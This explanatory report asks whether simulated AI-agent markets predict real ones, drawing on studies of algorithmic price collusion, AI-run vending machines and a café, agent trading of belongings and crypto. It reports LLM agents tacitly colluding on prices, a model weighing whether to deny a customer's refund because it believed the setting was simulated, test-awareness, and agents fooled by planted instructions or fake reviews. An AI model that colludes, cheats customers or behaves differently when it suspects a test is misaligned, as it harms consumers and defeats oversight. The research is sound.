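Exact prices and market shares carry over least reliably from simulations to real markets, because they depend on almost everything in the simulation. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a seller's agent suggested a new description for one product, and nothing else changed. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 did the buying, and by 5.6 points with another model. In three quarters of the combinations of product category and model, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The gains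 also depend on competitors doing nothing, because sellers can't all gain market share if they all improve their descriptions.

Market shares also depend on what happened earlier. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) attributes them to feedback and path dependence as well as competition, so a seller that gets ahead by luck may stay ahead. When GPT-5.1 agents traded repeatedly in the markets for expert services, individual sellers ended up with the vast majority of customers. It is much safer to predict that such a market will become concentrated than to predict which seller will dominate it.

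*MiniCorp* similarly judges its simulated market mainly on whether the market responds to business decisions in the right direction, at the right speed and with the right trade-offs. It treats numerical matches only as supporting evidence.

### Six agents for 25 days

Most simulated markets are also tiny. Chupilkin's had eight traders, and Tang and colleagues' had ten sellers per platform. The worlds in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) each contain six identical agents and last 25 days, and the main experiment consists of 12 such worlds. Each agent starts with 38 units of energy and uses 3 a day, plus a little for every call to the language model, so it has to get more within 13 days.

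Lee and colleagues propose that a real society of agents needs four things: individual objectives, shared rules, freedom for members to decide how to act, and a large population that keeps interacting. They think no existing system has all four. Economic simulations usually give agents competing objectives, but many have only two agents, which interact through a fixed procedure. One social simulation reached 10,000 agents, but they shared cooperative goals.

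Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large population and few restrictions on what agents can discuss, but outsiders can't tell which posts the agents decided to write and which their users told them to write. It therefore reveals little about how agents would behave if left to pursue their owners' interests.

The size of the simulation matters because some failures occur only among many agents. Four buyers and four sellers can form 16 trading pairs, while a thousand of each can form a million. Lee and colleagues describe a rule for taking turns that works well in a small group but breaks down in a large one, because agents learn to get in first by flooding the channel with messages. A simulation with only six agents wouldn't reveal this problem, even if they were exact copies of the deployed ones.

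## Did simulations of pricing algorithms foresee what happened in real markets?

Firms used software to set prices long before language models could do it. Economists simulated that software and later measured what happened to real prices, which makes it the closest precedent for using simulations to predict agent economies. The simulations correctly predicted that prices can rise when competing sellers all use such software, but it is still unclear whether real prices rise for the same reason as simulated ones.

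### How two programs learned to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products, which cost each firm 1 per unit to make. In every period both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time, and the cheaper firm sells more. If each firm maximized its profit for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

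A simple learning program known as a Q-learner sets each firm's price. It starts with no knowledge of demand and keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the long-run profit from each price. The estimates depend on the two prices from the previous period, so the table has 225 rows (one for each pair of prices) and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates a single entry:

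new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next row)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, which Calvano and colleagues set at 0.95. Suppose α is 0.15 and the program has just charged a price whose estimate was 5.00. It earned 0.30, and the best estimate in the next row is 5.20:

0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20) = 5.04

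The program chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs for each combination of settings. On average, profits were between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although the programs had no instruction to cooperate and couldn't communicate.

Programs can charge high prices without colluding if they haven't discovered that a price cut would raise their profits. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had been forced to cut its price lost more from this punishment than it had gained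 from the cut.

Punishment requires a memory of past prices and enough weight on future profits. They also tested programs that lacked one or the other, and most of the extra profit disappeared. This makes it much more likely that punishment kept prices high.

### Would real firms wait that long?

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If firms changed their prices every five minutes, that would take eight years.

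*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines how Q-learners reach these prices. Its published version concludes that the programs learn to collude too slowly to matter for a firm's goals. Collusion also requires the firms to start the same program at the same moment, with the same settings and list of possible prices, even though the first alternative the researchers tried earned more. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate so closely. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) likewise reports that it is hard for all firms to earn extra profit unless they share settings.

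Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Prices began to rise long before the programs settled, and firms could train their programs in a simulator before using them. To see how much that training would help against a new competitor, they paired trained programs with new partners. The extra profit fell from 85% of the possible amount to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training therefore speeds up later learning, but programs still have to learn to coordinate with each new rival.

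The way a program learns also affects the prices it settles on. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. Programs that learn only from the price they charged can end up near the monopoly price, while the others can end up at the competitive price. An earlier paper by the same economists reports this difference even when the programs give no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment by a rival can't explain the high prices. One possible explanation is that a program tries a low price while its rival's price is also low, earns little, and rarely tries it again.

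To predict prices from a simulation, one would therefore need to know how the real software learns, which firms rarely disclose.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) estimated its effect on margins, using prices that stations must report to a public authority. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the study in an article with the same main title.

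There was no public record of which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They looked at how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, how it responded to changes in the oil price, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

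Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station with growing traffic, for instance, might both buy the software and raise its prices. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, reasoning that headquarters may subsidise new technology for all its stations. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, and by much more where stations had local competitors.

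In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them had adopted pricing algorithms than if none had. Margins did not rise if only some had, according to the passage of the study that Harrington (2024) quotes. An earlier draft had estimated an increase of 9% for stations with competitors, and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. Both versions show an increase, though its estimated size changed considerably.

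The increase was gradual and took a couple of years. A station would have to change its price every 75 seconds to get through 850,000 periods in two years. At ten changes a day, it would get through only about 7,300. So the stations can't have learned to collude from scratch at the speed of Calvano and colleagues' programs. They may have used software that learned faster or had trained on past data, as its suppliers advertise, or their margins may have risen for another reason.

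### What the simulation got right

German stations began adopting the software three years before Calvano and colleagues published their results, so the simulation was not a forecast in the ordinary sense. But Clark and Ershov describe the petrol study as the first to measure the effects of widespread adoption, so the simulation was not fitted to a known answer either. It implied that prices would rise where competing sellers all used learning software, and prices did rise in German markets where this happened.

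The field data can't show whether the simulation predicted the size of the effect correctly. In the simulation, the price rises from 1.47 to 1.78, which increases the markup over cost from 0.47 to 0.78, or by about two thirds. In small German markets, the markup rose by almost 40%. These figures are fairly close, but Calvano and colleagues hadn't designed their market to resemble petrol retailing, and the German stations may already have been charging more than the competitive price before 2017.

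The mechanism is also uncertain. In markets where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulation. However, a faster reaction to competitors was one of the four signs used to identify adoption, so the method would tend to select stations that had started reacting faster. This selection doesn't explain why the change appeared only for price cuts, but a simple instruction to match any lower price would.

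Competing stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. Harrington notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A supplier that pooled data from competitors could help them coordinate without any program learning to collude. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any supplier or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively, and the researchers could not see which program each station used.

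Later field studies also point to higher prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown, which found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. In the petrol study, by contrast, margins rose only if every station in a small market had adopted pricing software. The original simulation can't explain this difference because all of its firms used learning software. Lee also cites a study by Leon Musolff that found patterns consistent with unspoken collusion among sellers on Amazon.

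### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need the long learning period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own results from the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The prompt didn't mention collusion, and the agents couldn't exchange messages.

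Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. In one, they repeated this goal and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The average price was 1.69 with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. With the other prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents whether a lower price would typically sell more, the agents said yes every time, whether or not their prompt mentioned undercutting.

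The two prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. In a later test, Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory this should lower prices, because punishment comes later than the gain from undercutting, but the average price hardly changed. They also gave the prompt that repeated the profit goal to GPT-5.2 in February 2026:

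| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting mentioned | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting mentioned and early profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit goal repeated | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Wording mattered even more in an auction where two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. GPT-4 bidders earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when told in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits, but 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

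Other researchers have simulated firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee describes an experiment by Ryan Lin and colleagues in which two firms, run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, could each make two products. Each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, so each had one market largely to itself. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats this experiment with newer models. According to Lee, telling the agents not to collude didn't help, but an external enforcement system did. Pairing models from different developers didn't reliably prevent collusion.

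Lee's experiment has four firms, which should make high prices harder to sustain. When all four firms used the same model, those using Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek Flash. Firms using GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

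When firms in a market used different models, the level of collusion depended on which models took part. Adding Gemini tended to make markets more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and adding Claude made them less so. When each of the four firms ran a different model, the market was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A forecast based on copies of one popular model could therefore overestimate or underestimate collusion.

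### Collusion, or a failure to compete?

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* raises a more basic objection. Prices above the competitive level are evidence of collusion only if agents that aren't colluding would reach that level, and the agents in the paper's double auctions did not fully reach it. High prices may therefore result from agents competing badly rather than colluding.

GPT-5 nano set very high prices, but its profits were no higher than under competition. A researcher who looked only at prices would have counted this as extreme collusion. Two GPT-5 nano firms out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

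The objection fits GPT-4 less well. When Fish and colleagues made GPT-4 the only seller, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs of one test, so it could solve the simpler problem. They also found evidence that its reasoning about rivals affected its prices. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked for the next price again. This raised prices by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

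So concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices, but the concern may have been exaggerated. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on its own previous price and its rival's. For the prompt that repeated the profit goal, the weights were 0.484 and 0.103. If one firm permanently cuts its price by 10 cents, the other should eventually cut its own by:

10 × 0.103 / (1 − 0.484) = 2 cents

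Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and each earns 32.7 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.70 and the other follows only to 1.78, the first earns 34.5. Undercutting is therefore profitable, which it would not be if the rival punished it effectively. The estimate of the rival's response is based on ordinary price changes, so the response to a sudden large cut could be stronger. But when Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different prompts, the firm whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival.

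Lee's more stable markets show a similar weakness. Once prices had settled in mixed markets, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. It kept its price high while DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and earned more. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others follow just below it. High prices can evidently last without reliable punishment, at least when the leader keeps its price high despite earning less.

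Customers pay the same high price either way, but the cause affects how long it lasts. If the agents are overlooking a profitable price cut, a better model or a more aggressive competitor could bring prices down, but if they are punishing price cuts effectively, better models might sustain high prices more easily. GPT-5.2 still charged well above the competitive price two years after the first GPT-4 experiments, so better models have not solved the problem so far. A more direct test would hide rivals' past prices from the agents, much as Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory. If prices stayed high, punishment could not be the reason.

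The German data can't settle this question, because the petrol software predates today's language models. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, so field evidence may follow. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. That study covers AI pricing in general, so it provides little evidence on whether language models punish price cuts. Real agents may also have more ways to coordinate than these experiments allowed. In a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents that could message each other used their messages to collude.

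Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulation of its industry. An authority would have to test competitors' programs together, because a program's behavior may depend on the others, as it did for the trading agents that joined bubbles only when others started them. It would also have to preserve what the programs had learned about one another, because the experiment with new partners showed that high prices can depend on it.

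## Where simulations can be compared with real trials, do they agree?

Economists had to compare simulated pricing programs with petrol stations that ran different software. Language-model agents allow somewhat closer comparisons, because a few have run real shops, traded people's belongings and invested real money, and similar agents have done much the same in simulation.

In both the simulations and the real trials, agents can complete a sale without help, and the choice of model affects who gets the better deal. The results differ most on profit, with agents that made money in a simulated vending business mostly losing it in real ones. None of these simulations was a forecast of the trial it resembles, so a match or mismatch is weaker evidence than a test of a prediction made in advance.

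### A vending business, simulated and real

Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see what goes wrong. In *Vending-Bench* (2026), a conference talk, co-founder Lukas Petersson recalls that in 2024 the founders wanted to know whether a model could run a whole business. They doubted it could, and settled on a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, estimate demand and set its own prices. None of this is hard to do once, but the agent has to keep doing it for months of simulated time.

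In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, according to Steel.dev, which catalogues tests of AI agents. But every model had some runs that collapsed. The agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, drift into irrelevant activity, and rarely recover. The simulated customers could only buy or not buy, and couldn't message the agent to ask for a discount.

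Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025 (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment, and employees could message the agent on Slack. Parts of the trial were still simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

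The agent found suppliers quickly and refused dangerous requests, but it lost money, largely because of how it dealt with customers. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, the agent stocked up on metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused its steepest loss. It gave discount codes to people who asked for them. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent said it would stop but was offering discounts again within days. It also passed up $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

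One episode did resemble the collapses in the simulation. The agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It soon returned to normal, which simulated agents rarely did, but one episode isn't enough evidence that recovery is easier in a real shop.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes the same result across seven more real vending machines, run by six different models in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines sold over $14,000 worth of goods, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1, then agreed when a customer asked to buy $50,000 of credit and pay the $1,000 price out of that credit.

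On most days, people at every site tried several times to trick the agents, and Andon Labs accepts that this makes the trials less realistic. Ordinary shoppers may therefore cause smaller losses, though a trick that works would presumably spread among them. Wall Street Journal reporters talked another machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

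A second phase of Project Vend went better. However, IntuitionLabs points out in its review that nobody can tell which changes helped, because Anthropic introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles together.

### Simulated and real profits

Andon Labs also revised the simulation. The new version, Vending-Bench 2, draws on the real machines, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It adds hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, but Epoch AI doesn't mention adding customers who haggle, the main problem in the first shop. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. Because the new version was partly modeled on the shops, any agreement between the simulation and the shops may now come partly from that modeling.

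In another version, several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports the balances from one such contest, in which the agents could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

Meanwhile, Andon Labs had moved on to larger real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, where agents hire and manage people.

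| Model | Business | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulated vending machine | Early 2025 | Profit in most runs |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Shop in Anthropic's office | Spring 2025 | Loss |
| Six models | Seven real vending machines | Up to August 2025 | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stockholm café | From April 2026 | Loss of 6,000 (currency not stated), before fixed costs |
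| Claude Opus 5 | Simulated vending machine with competitors | August 2026 | Average final balance of $11,182 |
| Claude (version not stated) | San Francisco shop | September 2026 | Losing money |
| Not stated | Stockholm café | November 2026 | Still no profit |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a final balance differs from a profit and a café is a different business from a vending machine. The company also moved to a harder business as the models improved. Petersson says the vending machines barely worked at first, worked after about six months, and then became too easy, so the company opened a café. The table therefore doesn't show that current models would fail with a real vending machine. A real vending machine would be the fairest comparison with the simulation, but Petersson gave no profit figures for one.

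The disagreement also depends on how the simulated results are judged. Someone who checked only whether the agents made a profit in simulation would have expected the real shops to make one too. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Epoch AI notes that even the best models reach only a small fraction of this. That gap would have been a reason to expect the agents to be poor managers.

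### What the café and the San Francisco shop added

Within a month of opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on set-up costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days the agent ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

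Hanna Petersson, who also works at Andon Labs, blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When old orders no longer fit, the agent forgets that it placed them. Agents in the original simulation also forgot orders, so the simulation had revealed a weakness that later cost real money. But Steel.dev reports that the simulated failures were not clearly linked to how full the context window was. Either the forgetting had different causes in the simulation and the café, or one of the explanations is wrong. A larger context window would help the café only if Petersson is right.

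Other mistakes had no counterpart in the vending simulation. When Andon Labs asked the café's agent to justify its opening hours, it studied past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because it had sold nothing outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. An agent running a vending machine can't make this mistake, because the machine doesn't close. A vending machine also has no staff to manage. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent running the San Francisco store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it was reminded of the attendance policy, which it had written and then forgotten.

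The café also offers a weak test of the simulated rankings. Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, partly because Gemini had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 was third in the simulated ranking that Petersson presented, and no Gemini model was in the top three. GPT-5.5 also seemed to do better in the café, which agrees with that ranking. But Gemini ran the café during its opening, when newspaper coverage brought in unusual customers, and Petersson considers the comparison too messy to show much. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate, perhaps excessively so, since it refused a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers.

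The café was still unsuccessful after the change of model. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the language model cost at least as much as the café took in. The location or the market may partly explain why there were so few customers, and without a similar café run by a person, nobody can say how much of the loss the agent caused.

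### When the model suspects a simulation

In one simulated run, a customer asked for a refund on a defective item. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 considered not paying it, giving as a reason that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The quotation is from the slides of Petersson's talk, published by AI Engineer (2026).

Simulation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that its setting is simulated or a test. It creates a difference between simulation and deployment even when the software is identical. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 recognised conventional tests, made up mainly of synthetic examples, almost 100% of the time when asked whether they came from a test or from real use. The figure doesn't show whether the model would have suspected a test without being asked, or whether the suspicion would have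 changed its behaviour. A market simulation might also be harder to recognise.

Simulation awareness can change behaviour in either direction, which makes it harder to allow for. A model may cheat more than it would in a real shop if it treats the simulation as harmless, or less if it treats it as a test. A low rate of cheating in simulation is therefore not a safe upper limit for the deployed agent, and a high rate may overstate how often that agent will cheat.

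A deployed agent can also mistake real use for a test, as GPT-5.2 did with 5.4% of the real conversations OpenAI showed it. If an agent reasoned about a real customer as Claude Fable 5 did about a simulated one, that customer could lose a refund.

### Copying a live business

Andon Labs now tries to make simulations harder to recognise by starting them from a real business. The company copies an agent's whole history and surroundings at a chosen moment, then lets the copy continue with simulated events. Everything the copy remembers from before that moment really happened. Petersson said that this greatly reduces simulation awareness and that a model can't possibly detect the change in the first few turns, but gave no figures. In a live demonstration, a copy of the San Francisco shop's agent described itself as running a "very real store", which fits the claim but is only one answer from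 one agent.

The method also makes it possible to repeat an event that happened only once. Andon Labs runs radio stations managed by language models, and a Gemini model had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. The company copied the station at the moment of the request and gave several models the same decision, 25 times each:

| Model | Share of trials in which it played the song |
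|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

In some trials, Gemini noted the song's history, wrote that it had to be careful, and then played the song. A researcher who only asked the model whether the song was appropriate would have missed this.

With 25 trials, the experiment clearly separates Grok from GPT-5.5, but it can't show that a model never plays the song. A model that agreed one time in ten would have a 7% chance of refusing all 25 times (0.9²⁵). Andon Labs also chose this moment because something had gone wrong there, so the percentages don't measure how often such a request arrives or how models handle ordinary ones. The real station received the request only once, so we can't use it to check the rate of about one half.

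A copy also becomes less realistic the longer it runs. The agent's first decision is based on real history, but a copied café that runs for another month needs invented customers again, and Petersson doubts that anyone can imitate real ones completely. The method is therefore much better suited to predicting how an agent will respond to a particular request than to predicting whether the business will survive for several months.

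### Invented restaurants and real belongings

The other close pair is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, which uses invented diners and restaurants, and Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. In both, buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate in ordinary language.

| | *Magentic Marketplace* | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | December 2025 |
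| Participants | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented | 69 employees |
| Models | Several developers' models | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| How agents meet | The buyer's agent searches and sends messages | Software gives agents turns at random in a shared channel |
| Measure of success | Welfare, calculated from invented preferences | Prices, number of deals and a survey |

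Bansal and colleagues published their simulation before Project Deal took place, but they were studying restaurants and contractors, and their simulation was not a forecast of it. Anthropic did not set out to test their results.

Project Deal was partly a simulation. Anthropic interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, turned the answers into instructions for an agent, and ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets every agent ran on Opus, and in the other two each person's agent had an even chance of running on Haiku, a smaller model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees didn't find out which until they had completed a survey about all four.

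The real market produced 186 deals and the other three produced 596, or about 199 each. The agents did the same thing in all four markets, and goods were exchanged in the real one only after trading had ended, so the similar totals are not evidence that simulated markets predict real ones. The four markets mainly show how much the results vary by chance and by model.

Unlike the simulation, the real market involved people who had to live with the results. They handed over their own belongings, and one of them received a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The Microsoft simulation counts an order as a complete success if it contains everything on the customer's list, and its formula doesn't consider whether the customer has already eaten.

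### Where the two markets agree

In both the Microsoft simulation and Project Deal, agents could handle a whole transaction, from finding a partner to closing the deal. Search was the weak point in the Microsoft simulation. When Bansal and colleagues gave the customers' agents the three best matches straight away, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With a realistic search tool, they did worse, though still better than picking at random among restaurants with the right dishes. Project Deal can't confirm this because nobody knows the best possible set of trades among its more than 500 real items.

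The choice of model mattered in both. In the mixed markets of Project Deal, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Opus agents sold the same items for more, as described earlier, and paid $2.45 less than Haiku agents when buying. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle for $38. This is strong evidence because Anthropic assigned the models at random, although the price comparison covers only items that sold.

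In the simulation, the model affected how well it chose for the customer rather than how hard it bargained. Both results support the claim that the model matters, but the size of the effect in one can't be inferred from the other.

The two markets measured success differently. Bansal and colleagues know exactly how well each simulated customer did. Anthropic's participants were real people who could report only how satisfied they felt, and their reports hardly reflected the price differences, so a survey alone would have missed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance.

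### What only one of them tested

In the Microsoft simulation, sellers who answered first had a large advantage. Across models, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors. A restaurant's position in the search results mattered much less for the strongest models. If the proposals are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first. But when agents choose this way, sellers benefit from answering quickly instead of from offering better prices or quality.

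Project Deal couldn't have shown such a race, because agents took turns at random and none could gain by replying faster. In one sale, an Opus agent did compare offers. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers had bid. But that agent was selling, and in the simulation the buyers showed the bias. A proper test would need a market where sellers compete to answer the same request.

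Manipulation is also missing from Project Deal. Anthropic says that it didn't make its market especially competitive or adversarial, and colleagues who will see each other again have little reason to cheat one another. In the simulation, besides planting instructions, Bansal and colleagues had restaurants claim fake awards, invent reviews, or warn of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these tricks, but fake awards and invented popularity drew extra payments from two small open models. The good behaviour in Project Deal is therefore no evidence against the simulation's finding that some agents can be manipulated. The vending machines are better evidence because real customers constantly manipulated those agents, though in conversation rather than through planted text.

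Anthropic's trial also can't be used to check the simulation's result on the number of options, because the company kept the number of items the same throughout. In the simulation, longer lists of search results lowered welfare. Contacting more restaurants doesn't fully explain this, since most models contacted only a few however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every restaurant on the list, but this did not improve its results.

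In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain hard made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues did not vary this instruction in their simulation, so it provides no evidence for or against that result.

*BazaarBench (2026)* simulates a market much more like Project Deal. Its 100 agents buy and sell second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, with items and prices from a public sample of more than 20,000 eBay listings. Researchers can copy the market on day 30 and continue it for a week under different conditions. However, the owners are still invented, and the simulation came out ten months after Anthropic's trial.

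### Play money and real money

The largest record of agents handling real money comes from cryptocurrency trading. DX Research Group first ran a simulation in which 36,651 agents used play money to trade tokens they had created. It then ran a live market from February 26 to March 18, 2026, in which 3,505 people each funded an agent with real cryptocurrency. Owners could set five sliders, including one for how often to trade, and write a strategy in plain language, but only the agents could make ordinary trades. All of these agents ran on the same Qwen model. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both markets.

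Buying came in waves in both the play-money market and the live market. In the play-money market, a few tokens attracted most of the attention and most attracted almost none. In the live market, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all saw the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. The two markets agree on the direction of the effect, but this is a weak test of simulation, because people produce similar waves and copies of one model reading the same data are almost certain to move together.

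Before the launch, the researchers also tested about 2,000 agents at a time in a trial environment and fixed the faults they found. In one test, agents on the highest trading setting traded less than agents on a middle setting because they treated a rough numerical guideline in the prompt as a fixed target. After the researchers removed the number, agents on higher settings traded more, as intended. This pattern held with real money, where agents traded in 2.8% of turns on the lowest setting and 16.8% on the highest.

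The tests predicted the size of another effect less well. In the tests, many agents justified sales with rules that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Changes to the prompt reduced this from 57% to 3% of decisions to sell. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a follow-up by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), found invented rules in 13.3% of trades in the live market at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The test figures cover only sales and the live figures cover all trades, so they don't measure the gap exactly, but invented rules were still more common in the live market than the test result would have led people to expect.

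Most owners lost money in the live market, where the median return was 0.492 times the stake and 16.2% of the agents finished with a profit. Nobody could have forecast these losses from the play-money market, and Barton and colleagues say it was no evidence of reliability in real trading because its currency was worthless. The live market also charged a fee of 2.3% per trade.

Even a live trial can be a poor guide to the next one. In the first system, agents usually obeyed the slider when it conflicted with their owners' written strategies. In a later system from the same group, with the same five sliders, agents followed the written strategies and traded far more often than the slider allowed. Most accounts in the later system held imaginary money but traded at real prices. In a week in August 2026, 15% of them made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same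 exchange. Accounts with real money would probably have done worse, because the imaginary trades never moved the price and the system was slower than the real exchange to close losing positions.

### Share trading on past and present prices

Simulations of share trading are usually backtests, in which an agent trades through past prices and news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a survey in which agents beat their strongest rivals by 15% to 30% in annual return, but each test covered one short period with arbitrary dates. When other researchers tested such strategies over 20 years and more than 100 shares, most of the advantage disappeared. In DeepFund, a test on live markets, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days.

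The main US share index fell by 6.9% during the live test, so an agent that lost 3% would still have beaten the market. DeepFund also tested different agents from the ones with the impressive backtests, so the gap between the two results could come from the agents, the period or the method.

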